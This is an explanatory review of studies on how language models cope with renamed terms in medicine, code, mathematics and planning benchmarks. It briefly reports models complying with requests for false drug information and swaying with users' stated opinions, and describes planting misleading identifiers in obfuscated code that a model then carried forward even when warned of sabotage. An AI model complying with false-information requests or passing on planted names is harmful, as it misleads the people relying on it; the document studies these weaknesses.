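### Two names for one drug

Drug names make better synonyms, because official registers record which names belong to the same substance. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* (2024) explains that a drug has a chemical name, a generic name and a brand name. For one painkiller, these are 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid, ibuprofen and Advil. Patients often use brand names, and *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) describes them as typical of prescriptions. It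 quotes a real note that reads "microlax miroenema", a brand name followed by a misspelling.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built RABBITS, a dataset that swaps brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions. Models available in the first half of 2024 scored lower after the swap, even though answering a question about ibuprofen takes the same facts when the drug is called Advil. Gallifant and colleagues identify contamination as one possible cause, since a memorised exam question would normally contain only the original name.

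There is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models didn't know which names went together. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 could match generic and brand names almost perfectly, but they often failed to act on that knowledge. When the researchers made illogical requests for false information about 50 pairs of equivalent names, all three GPT models complied every time. The larger Llama model refused most often, in only 21 of the 50 cases.

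Those refusal rates reflect a model's tendency to comply as well as its medical reasoning, because a model may detect that a request makes no sense and comply anyway. But they do show that a model that can match two names when asked won't necessarily use the match when it isn't told to. Similarly, answering an exam question about Advil requires a fact about ibuprofen, and the model has to make the connection unprompted.

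Replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" also removes a clue to the drug's class, since the ending "-profen" marks non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and ketoprofen. A model could do worse with the brand name because it had been relying on the ending, a shortcut that Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes in the Olmo 3 model. In that case, the original score overstated its knowledge of the drugs, even if the model had never seen the exam.

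To separate these explanations, researchers could write new questions, which the model can't have memorised, and pose each one with both names. They could then compare generic names that have an informative ending with those that don't. If the drop occurs only in the first group, the lost ending is probably the cause. If it occurs in both, the model probably has trouble retrieving facts from an equivalent name.

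Using a drug's chemical name would test something different from using its brand name. A chemist who had never heard of ibuprofen could work out its structure from "2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid", but not from "Advil". A model that fails with the chemical name may therefore be poor at reading chemical notation, while one that fails with the brand name has failed to use a fact it had to learn separately.

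### Technical and plain wording

Medicine also has pairs of technical and everyday terms, such as "pyrexia" and "fever". In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used a program called BioSyn to replace medical terms in questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of medical exam questions. The models were older ones: GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and the small medical models ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

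After the synonym swaps, Alkaeed's response rate fell from 99.2% to 96.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 98.1% to 95.7% for BioBERT. It's unclear what these figures measure, because Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses but in places treats it as accuracy. If it were accuracy, BioBERT would have scored 98% on a difficult medical exam, which is hard to believe of a 2019 model that wasn't built to write answers. With about 100 prompts per condition, the fall amounts to roughly three answers, and Alkaeed reports no repeat run to compare it with.

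The synonyms are also unreliable. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is fine, but another of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it. The procedure picks the BioSyn candidate most similar to the original term. Words for an activity and its instrument appear in the same sentences, so they can count as similar without being interchangeable.

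Rewording a prompt can change the format of an answer, which a study of accuracy might miss. In one example in the paper, a model had to diagnose a heavy smoker with a chronic cough and return the result with the labels "answer" and "explanation". With the reworded prompt, it still correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labelled the diagnosis "My answer is". An automatic marker that looked for the label "answer" could have marked the diagnosis wrong.

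A model can also get a question wrong simply because it doesn't know a technical term. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, medical terms as they appeared in patients' records and asked it to pick the right definition from five similar ones. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A version with extra medical training scored 74.1%, which is no better and may be slightly worse.

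Plain wording can lower scores too. In *Evaluating LLM Multiple Choice Question Answering Ability*, a student report from Brown University, Bashir had five models rewrite questions for audiences ranging from "Professional" to "Toddler", then answer their own versions. The questions came from MedMCQA and from SciQ, a collection of science questions. Accuracy fell slightly as the jargon decreased, though it rose from "Professional" to "College" and fell sharply only from "Elementary School" to "Toddler".

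Bashir suggests that jargon may steer a model towards text by experts, which is more accurate than what laypeople write. That could be true, but a simpler explanation is that the rewriting changed the questions. Even in the "College" version, one model turned a question about detecting spermine in semen into one about spermidine, a different compound. Other questions mainly test whether the reader knows a technical term, so explaining the term in simple words either gives away the answer or removes what the question tests. A medical exam question rewritten for a toddler will often lose the details that distinguish the right option from the others.

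### Patients' questions about treatments

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, avoided some of these problems by giving the models the evidence along with the question. They took the treatment and the condition from each of a set of published medical reviews and inserted both into fixed question templates. The models had to base their answers on the supplied summaries of the clinical trials that the review covered. The eight models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The other six were open models, two of them trained specially for medicine.

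The study changed two features of the questions separately. The first was framing, meaning whether the question leaned towards a good or a bad result. "Does X work for Y?" became "Does X not work for Y?", and "How effective is X for Y?" became "How ineffective is X for Y?" The second was language style, so "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

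Yun and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each answer by the treatment's reported effect on an outcome: higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they had the same label. For a baseline, the tested models answered the positive question twice. This is a suitable baseline because it shows how often the answers differ when the wording stays the same.

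| Questions | Agreement when the positive question was repeated | Agreement between positive and negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Technical, single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Technical, four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Technical wording, in the comparison of styles | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain wording, in the comparison of styles | 75.5% | 71.9% |

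Even when the question and evidence were identical, almost a quarter of the pairs of answers differed in their conclusions. When one question was phrased positively and the other negatively, 28% differed. Compared with the baseline, framing therefore accounts for about four percentage points of the disagreement, a small but clear effect that appeared in all eight models.

In the conversations the gap grew to almost eight points, but there the user did more than rephrase a question. In one version, the user said a friend had done well on the treatment, and the user finally decided to take it. In the other, the friend had done badly and the user decided against it. The models were responding to the user's opinion, so this part of the result has more to do with persuasion than with changes of wording.

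Rewording some of the single questions also changed what they asked for. Someone who asks whether studies show that a treatment is harmful wants different studies from someone who asks whether they show that it is good, so a fair answer might stress different results. That can't explain the whole effect, because the largest difference was between "How effective" and "How ineffective" questions, which the same evidence answers.

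Language style had no detectable effect on agreement (p = 0.858) or on the size of the framing effect (p = 0.491). The first null result is informative because its standard error rules out a change in agreement of more than about one percentage point in either direction. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many of the answers concern the same reviews and so aren't independent.

Yun and colleagues compared plain questions with other plain questions, and technical questions with other technical ones, so they measured agreement within each style, not between styles. Suppose a model always concluded that radiotherapy helped when the question used technical terms, and that it made no difference when the question used plain terms. Agreement would be 100% within each style, and the comparison would show no effect. Measuring a flip rate between styles would require pairing each plain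 question with its technical counterpart and comparing the two answers.

The supplied evidence may also have made up for differences in wording. "Treatment after surgery" covers far more than radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and "womb cancer" covers more than carcinosarcoma. A model that had only the question would have to guess which treatment the patient meant, but one that also had the trial summaries could find the answer in them. The simplified terms are less precise, though gross errors are unlikely because a physician and a specialist in health communication helped to check them.

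Patients usually have no such summaries to attach. Yun and colleagues point out that if a chatbot searches for evidence using the patient's own words, plain wording may lead it to different documents. They cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 that could look up sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of questions from the public, but did better on questions from medical experts. Experts and laypeople also ask about different things, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gap.

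### Remembered answers and faulty synonyms

As in the tax-law study, a model may give the same answer after a rewording because it remembers the answer from training. MMLU, SQuAD, GSM8K and MedMCQA had all been public for years before the newest models in these studies appeared, so their questions may well be in the training text. Such contamination may also cause a drop in accuracy after a rewording, as Gallifant and colleagues suspect with the drug names. A meaning-preserving edit therefore can't confirm or rule out contamination by itself.

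Faulty synonyms can make a competent model look fragile. The best check is to give both versions of the questions to people who know the subject. Suppose a model loses eight points on reworded medical questions. If physicians also lose eight points, the rewording is at fault, but if they lose none, the model is. A cheaper check is to have an expert judge only the edits that turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, without being told the result. The expert should also judge an equal number of edits that left the answer correct, to show whether faulty synonyms are more common among the failures.

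Even if the synonyms are perfect, a program that only associates words could pass the test on common pairs such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". The test is harder if the new name has no associations with the subject and the question defines that name.

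## Renaming symbols in code, mathematics and planning

Renaming the variables in a computer program provides a test of this kind. A variable gets its meaning from how the program uses it, whereas an invented word in an exam question means nothing until the examiner defines it. If a variable is renamed everywhere it occurs, and nothing else in the program already has the new name, the program behaves exactly as before, so nobody has to judge whether the new name is a good synonym. The same is true of the letters in a theorem and the labels in a logic puzzle.

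Programmers call the name of a variable or function an identifier. The function below has helpful identifiers. It counts how many temperatures in a list are above a threshold:

```python
def count_fevers(temperatures, threshold):
    fevers = 0
    for temperature in temperatures:
        if temperature > threshold: fevers += 1
    return fevers
```

Here is the same function with meaningless identifiers:

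```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v1:
        if v4 > v2: v3 += 1
    return v3
```

And here it is with misleading ones:

```python
def find_lowest(prices, discount):
    lowest = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > discount: lowest += 1
    return lowest
```

Given the list 36.8, 38.5, 39.1 and a threshold of 38, all three versions return 2. A model that predicts 2 for the version with helpful names but 36.8 for the one with misleading names has based its predictions on the names rather than the code.

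*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that apply metamorphic testing to code models, using edits such as renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one. The review notes that studies vary in how much detail they give about renaming, and the choice of new names matters a great deal.

Renaming symbols keeps the right answer the same but can make the question harder. A person would also find it harder to keep track of names such as `v1` to `v4`. A small drop in performance after renaming is therefore weaker evidence of word matching than it first appears.

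### Describing code and predicting its output

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the same programs with and without the original identifiers. In one task, the models described what the code was for, and GPT-4o graded each description against a reference. In the other, the models predicted the code's output for a given test.

The programs came from two collections. ClassEval consists of Python classes (bundles of related functions) that resemble everyday software and have long, descriptive names. LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to competition puzzles, where most names are already only one or two letters long. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after renaming. For the prediction task, the scores after renaming are for the simplest kind, which uses numbered placeholders such as `var1` and `method1`.

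| Model | Describing ClassEval classes | Predicting ClassEval output | Describing LiveCodeBench functions | Predicting LiveCodeBench output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 76.6 → 70.2 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 82.9 → 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 92.6 → 86.4 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 99.3 → 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 90.0 → 85.5 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 99.3 → 98.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 81.1 → 83.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 80.2 → 65.3 |

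The losses were by far the largest for describing classes, averaging 19 points. One class implements Minesweeper, which GPT-4o recognised when the code contained names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. Without those names, the model described the updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

Much of this loss may be reasonable, because names record what the author intended. When the fever function's names are meaningless, nothing indicates that the numbers are temperatures and not exam marks. "Counts the values above a limit" is then a correct description, but a marker who expects a mention of fevers will deduct points. Minesweeper is less clear-cut, since an experienced programmer might recognise the game from the way the grid works. On the competition puzzles, where the purpose lies mostly in the algorithm, descriptions lost only about three points.

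Attempts to recover original names also suggest that much of a programmer's intent can't be determined from the code alone. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek to restore the identifiers in methods from 51 recent Java projects. Even in the best setting, the models recovered only 16% of the names exactly. Exact matching is a strict standard, though. Qwen's `getResource`, for example, did not match the original `getURL` but would serve a reader almost as well.

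Predicting a program's output doesn't require knowing the author's intent, because the code and the input determine the answer, so a loss on this task is harder to excuse. When numbered placeholders replaced the names, scores fell by an average of about four points on ClassEval and seven on LiveCodeBench. But Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Although each score is an average over five runs, a six-point loss on 37 programs amounts to about two programs. The losses on LiveCodeBench varied widely, from less than one point for DeepSeek V3 to 15 for Llama 4.

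Le and colleagues found more direct evidence that some correct predictions came from memory. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for which the correct output differed from the one in the published test. When the programs had their original names, Llama 4 still gave the published output in nine LiveCodeBench cases. With misleading names, it did so in only three. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek V3 never repeated a published output on LiveCodeBench. For some models, then, familiar names seem to have triggered a remembered answer, and replacing them took away an unearned advantage.

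### Missing names and wrong names

Le and colleagues also tried three other kinds of new names in the prediction task. The averages below cover all four models.

| Identifiers | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Strings of characters that look almost alike | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
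| Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

The look-alike strings hurt performance most on both ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. Misleading names hurt it about as much as placeholders did on ClassEval and less than half as much on LiveCodeBench. If the models had worked out the output mainly from what the names mean, misleading names should have hurt most. The look-alike strings carry no false meaning, but they are harder to tell apart than ordinary words, even wrong ones, and would confuse a person too. This suggests that much of the loss comes from losing track of the variables.

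Older and smaller models may have relied more on the meaning of names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that misleading names hurt the performance of models related to CodeBERT more than random strings did.

Guzmán Lorenzo's own case study concerns a different danger, that a model may understand the code and still pass on a wrong name. Companies often obfuscate the JavaScript on their websites, rewriting it to work the same but be hard to read. Their tools may encode the names and scramble the order of the steps. Guzmán Lorenzo planted wrong names in a physics simulation before obfuscating it. For example, he named the strength of a repelling force `attraction` and the damping that slows objects down `amplification`. He then asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, to turn the code back into a readable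 program.

The wrong names appeared in the rewritten code in all eight baseline runs. Guzmán Lorenzo checked 17 runs for a correct description of the operation and found one in the same answer as the wrong names in 15 of them. For instance, one variable was still called `attraction` beside a comment that explained it as the strength of the repulsion. The model had evidently identified what the code did, so a simple failure of understanding doesn't explain the wrong names in these runs.

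Keeping the names could even be the right response, since someone who asks for the original program back may want the original names, including bad ones. But the model also kept the names in all nine runs in which the prompt asked it to verify them, including three in which the prompt warned of possible sabotage. When the prompt instead asked for a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none.

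The model kept even an implausible name, `combustion` in place of `repulsion`, in all five runs when the other names were equally out of place. But when every name came from electrical engineering, it replaced them all with suitable physics terms. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model may recognise a coherent set of names from the wrong field but leave a jumble of names unchanged. This is only a conjecture, because names from finance gave mixed results.

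In the few tests on readable code, the model corrected the wrong names, but Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of those tests only once and through a different interface. The main results are also limited because they come mostly from one model and two programs (the second, a route-finding algorithm, gave similar results), and Guzmán Lorenzo was the only judge of the comments and knew which names were wrong. A wrong name counted as surviving even if the correct name appeared elsewhere in the code, so some of the rewritten programs used both names rather than the wrong one throughout.

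### Program graphs and restored names

If models lose track of a program when its names disappear, giving them its structure directly might help. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, using a graph that shows how the parts of the code fit together grammatically, which step can follow which, and where each value goes. In the fever function, the graph would link the threshold to the comparison that uses it, whatever the threshold is called.

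In Chen and colleagues' system, CGBridge, a separate network reads the graph. A second component, the bridge, condenses the result into 32 vectors (lists of numbers) and places them in front of the code. The researchers trained these added parts on about 270,000 graphs and left the language model unchanged. They then replaced the names in a set of Python functions with random ones and asked for descriptions. Another language model rated each description from 0 to 4.

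| System | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 2.70 → 2.59 | 2.78 → 2.71 |
| Model with further training on the task | 2.85 → 2.36 | 2.83 → 2.40 |
| Unmodified model, graph written out as text | 2.66 → 1.90 | 2.96 → 2.13 |
| CGBridge | 3.18 → 3.13 | 3.23 → 3.22 |

The unmodified models lost only 4.1% for the smaller and 2.5% for the larger, and CGBridge reduced these losses to 1.6% and 0.3%. Losses were much larger, at 15% to 17%, in models that had received further training on describing code. That training apparently taught them to rely on names, which usually reveal a function's purpose.

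Adding the graph to the prompt as text didn't help, and the loss grew to about 28%. The benefit therefore depends on a component trained to use the graph. Both base models are small and date from 2024, so the remedy may matter less for a newer model.

These losses look small next to those in Le and colleagues' study, where models lost between 13% and 33% of their scores for describing classes. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues kept the names of outside library functions, since the code wouldn't run without them. When a function calls a library to download a web page, that call still shows much of the function's purpose. The ratings also counted fluency and coherence, which a vague description can have.

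Another possible remedy is to restore sensible names first. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested this on seven models. Each model translated short functions from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python, and automatic tests checked whether the translation worked. Of the five methods used to protect the code, two renamed identifiers, while the others added steps that never run, stripped out formatting or made changes designed to confuse language models.

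The strongest models scored about as well on the protected code as on the original. GPT-4.1, from 2025, passed 92.9% of the tests on the original code and 90.0% on the protected code, while Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Among the weaker models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6% and CodeLlama-7B from 57.1% to 48.9%.

Those figures combine all five methods, but Wen and colleagues also report results for renaming alone in Java. Renaming did not lower the average pass rate over the seven models, which was 54.1% on the original Java, 58.2% with names such as `v0` and `v1`, and 56.6% with random names. Meaningless names are unlikely to make code easier to understand, so something other than comprehension must have affected the scores. One possibility is the limit on answer length, which could cut off a model that reasons at length.

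The test may also have been too easy. Its 164 problems come from HumanEval, a public collection that may have been in the models' training data. The instructions also required the Python function to have a particular name, which could hint at the function's purpose.

When each model first restored the code and then translated its own restoration, six of the seven did worse than when they translated the protected version directly. GPT-4.1 fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. In one Java program, the restoration made a loop stop one item too early. Good names could still help in individual cases. For example, GPT-4.1 mistranslated a search routine whose variables were named `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once they were named `low`, `high` and `mid` again.

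### Variables in competition mathematics

Mathematicians choose letters freely, though convention gives some of them associations, such as *r* for a radius or *n* for a whole number. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether models depend on these associations. They built PutnamGAP from all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. Each problem has four renamed versions, which leave constants such as π alone. One of the problems concerns a buoy whose volume is *V* = (5/3)π*r*²*h*:

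| Version | *V* | *r* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue |
| Random | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

Across 18 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 from 2025, descriptive names did not change scores beyond noise. The other three kinds of names lowered scores slightly, with a median loss of 2.1 points for the most harmful kind.

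A fifth version changed the problem itself, and its answer, but kept the general plan of the proof. Here the median loss was 10.3 points. The strongest models did no better than the rest:

| Model | Original problem | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% |

Hao and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with carrying a plan over to a new setting, not with handling new names. But some of the changed problems may just be harder. The original buoy problem had a simple answer with a square root, while the changed version requires finding the root of a cubic equation.

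Another of their figures makes renaming look far more damaging. With renamed variables, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved under the original names. Both results can hold only if models also solved many renamed problems they had failed before, nearly offsetting the losses. On problems this hard, random variation between runs could produce that pattern, and measuring how much of the 40% is due to renaming would require a second run with the original names.

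A follow-up experiment also suggests that noise contributed to the failures. Four models retried problems that they had solved with the original names but failed after renaming. Giving them the opening of an expert's solution helped. Giving them the opening of their own earlier solution, with the new names filled in, did not help detectably more than a plain retry (p = 0.08). If the names had been the main obstacle, a correct start written in those names should have helped. In 28 cases, a plain retry succeeded where a retry with the expert's opening did not, so chance clearly played some part in the failures.

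### Mystery Blocksworld

Renaming experiments in planning have influenced the debate about whether language models can reason more than those in code or mathematics. Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Researchers describe such puzzles in a formal language, listing the actions, what must be true before each one and what it changes. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules under different names, so "pick up" might become "attack", although the action still lifts a block. Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, which searches through possible moves without using the meanings of names.

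The idea comes from an older "mystery" puzzle in planning research. PlanBench, a collection that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, made it a common test of language models. The new names are usually either random strings or ordinary words unrelated to blocks, as in the "deceptive" version used in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Early language models solved some ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but almost none of the renamed ones. Sceptics took this as strong evidence that the models were matching familiar text and couldn't plan.

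Recent models have largely overcome this failure on the small puzzles in PlanBench, which have at most five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without any added planning tools, averaged 97% across four PlanBench tests, including Mystery Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle with deceptive names. The standard deviation across the four tests was only one point, so the score on Mystery Blocksworld must have been within a few points of 97%. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and its scores varied much more between tests.

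High scores on PlanBench could partly reflect memory, since Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reduced this risk by generating 360 new problems in eight kinds of puzzle, then replacing every name with a random string. The problems are also much harder, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. A separate program checked every plan. The latest model they tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

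| Model | All problems (of 360) | Blocksworld only (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 19 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | 28 → 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 35 → 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 34 → 31 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems under either set of names, only three more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved with random strings. Renaming reduced the number of problems solved by 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smallest drop, by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, and by 100% for GPT-4.1, the only model in the table not trained to reason at length before answering. The old result was therefore true of the models tested at the time, but not of language models in general.

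Gemini 3.1 Pro may have used what it remembered about some of the puzzles, but this does not seem to explain its success with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their rules alone, but never identified the other four. If its success depended on recognition, renaming should have reduced its score far more on those four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group after the renaming, a drop of 7% for the recognised puzzles and 5% for the others.

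With random names, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning became much longer and sometimes reached the limit of about 65,000 tokens. Familiar names seem to reduce the amount of reasoning needed, so a model with a lower token limit may fail where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds.

Planning can become harder for a language model as more terms are renamed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms that describe the state of the blocks, such as "clear" and "on-table". One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% when all the terms were new. The puzzles stayed equally difficult, since their shortest solutions were unchanged. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed actions or moves that the rules didn't allow, such as lifting a block with another on top of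 it. These errors suggest that the model had trouble applying the rules under their new names, which can happen even when it is capable of finding a plan.

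## Replacing familiar words with invented ones

Researchers can rename the terms in an exam question, as long as they define each new word. The test rests on the idea that words are arbitrary labels. *MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "dog" and "chien", which name the same concept in English and French. A model that knows what an enzyme assay is should be able to answer a question that calls it something else and defines the new name, while a model that has learned only that "enzyme assay" tends to appear near "Tay-Sachs disease" should do worse.

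Students rarely need a test that replaces familiar words with invented ones. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A model may make errors that no student would, and an exam written for students could miss them.

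### Dummy words in MMLU

Wang and colleagues replaced key terms in all 57 subjects of MMLU, substituting a dummy word and the term's definition for each one. GPT-3.5 picked out the terms and wrote the definitions, and the researchers corrected about 4% of them.

In one question, the model has to choose the disease whose carriers can be identified by an enzyme assay. The options are cystic fibrosis, fragile X syndrome, oculocutaneous albinism and Tay-Sachs disease. The answer is Tay-Sachs, which results from the lack of an enzyme that a laboratory can measure. One version of the question replaced "enzyme assay" with "Hat", defined as any laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity. Another replaced the names of the four diseases with "Bard", "Jump", "Zelly" and "Dummy", each with a definition. The hardest version made both changes.

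With "Hat" in the question, GPT-4 ruled out the other three diseases and correctly chose Tay-Sachs. With the answers replaced, it recognised the first three diseases from their definitions but mistook "Dummy" for Huntington's disease, and it chose cystic fibrosis. It made the same mistake when both the question and the answers were changed.

The table shows accuracy on the whole test. The last column gives results for the hardest version, corrected for guessing as in the earlier table of synonym losses.

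| Model | Original | Question replaced | Answers replaced | Both replaced | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.7 | 61.6 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.1 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 69.5 | 25% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 68.6 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 54.6 | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 46.5 | 46% |
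| Llama 3 70B | 76.5 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 57.6 | 37% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorised terms. They suggest that replacing words in the answer options does more harm than replacing them in the question because the options are short and offer little context, while familiar options help a model work out what a reworded question is about.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Within each family, the stronger models lost a smaller share of their scores. If that trend continued, a 2026 model would lose less than GPT-4o did, but the table can't show how much less.

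### What a definition adds to a question

Part of the loss probably comes from how the invented words are defined rather than from missing knowledge. The definition of "Dummy" describes a rare genetic disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. It doesn't mention that an enzyme is missing, which is the one fact the question depends on, and it is vague enough that Huntington's disease is an understandable guess. A biologist would have to work out which disease the definition describes before using any knowledge of enzymes.

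The vague definition only partly excuses GPT-4's answer. When the diseases had their usual names, the model wrote that doctors diagnose cystic fibrosis with genetic and sweat tests, not enzyme tests. After the names changed, it correctly identified "Bard" as cystic fibrosis but contradicted its earlier answer by writing that enzyme assays can find carriers of the disease. With only one run of each version, the difference could be noise, but the test was designed to find this kind of error.

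Replacing terms also makes a question longer and harder to follow. In the hardest version of the enzyme question, the reader has to keep track of five new labels, some of which, such as "Hat" and "Jump", are ordinary words with distracting meanings. A good control would keep the original term and add the definition, as in "An enzyme assay, meaning any laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity, can identify carriers of...". If scores fell as far with this version, the extra text would explain the drop. Wang and colleagues did not include such a control or report how human experts do on the altered questions.

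Results for individual subjects also suggest that the format caused some of the drop in accuracy. On Moral Scenarios, where names such as "Jack" and "Luck" replaced "True" and "False", GPT-4o fell from 81.3% to 14.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so something about the new options must have led GPT-4o to choose wrong answers. When only the answers changed, GPT-4o lost an average of about 12 points in the humanities, or about 7 if this subject is left out.

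Context helped too. With both parts replaced, GPT-4o lost 31 points in philosophy but only four to eight in the three high-school history subjects, where many questions quote a long historical source. Wang and colleagues tried warning Gemini 1.0 Pro that some words would have arbitrary meanings, but this changed its average scores by less than a point.

### Definitions in later studies

More recent work suggests that models can use the definition of a word they have never seen. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on a definition in a particular source, asking each question with and without that definition. When the questions used made-up words, supplying the definition corrected most of the errors. Definitions that the models produced from their own knowledge did not, so the benefit came from the information in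 the source.

Familiar words with new meanings caused the most errors. Such words are common in contracts, where "delivery" might mean the moment when goods leave the warehouse. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in an extra-hard version of the enzyme question, where each disease's name was missing its last letter and was attached to the wrong definition. GPT-4 chose the option labelled "Tay-Sachs diseas", although the definition given there described fragile X syndrome. An invented word may be easier to handle than a known word used in a new sense, because it has no old meaning to conflict with the definition.

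MMLU-SR also requires a model to identify a concept from its definition and then recall something else about it, such as which enzyme is missing in Tay-Sachs disease. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested the first step with a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and names the thing described. Given a few examples, the models did this reliably, and larger ones were generally better. Scrambling the words of the description made them worse, so they were using its sentence structure as well as its keywords. This makes it less likely that models fail MMLU-SR because they can't interpret definitions at all.

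### "None of the others"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) removes familiar words in another way, by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The new option has no words connected with the subject, so a model can't choose it by association and has to reject each of the other options.

The experiment used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private collection of Spanish university-entrance tests, with both sets in English and Spanish. The table gives accuracy for seven of the 16 models on each test in its original language.

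| Model | MMLU, in English | Private test, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 → 65 | 93 → 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 40 | 89 → 62 |
| GPT-4o | 84 → 58 | 84 → 69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 → 30 | 77 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 → 60 | 77 → 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 → 9 | 68 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 → 29 | 48 → 15 |

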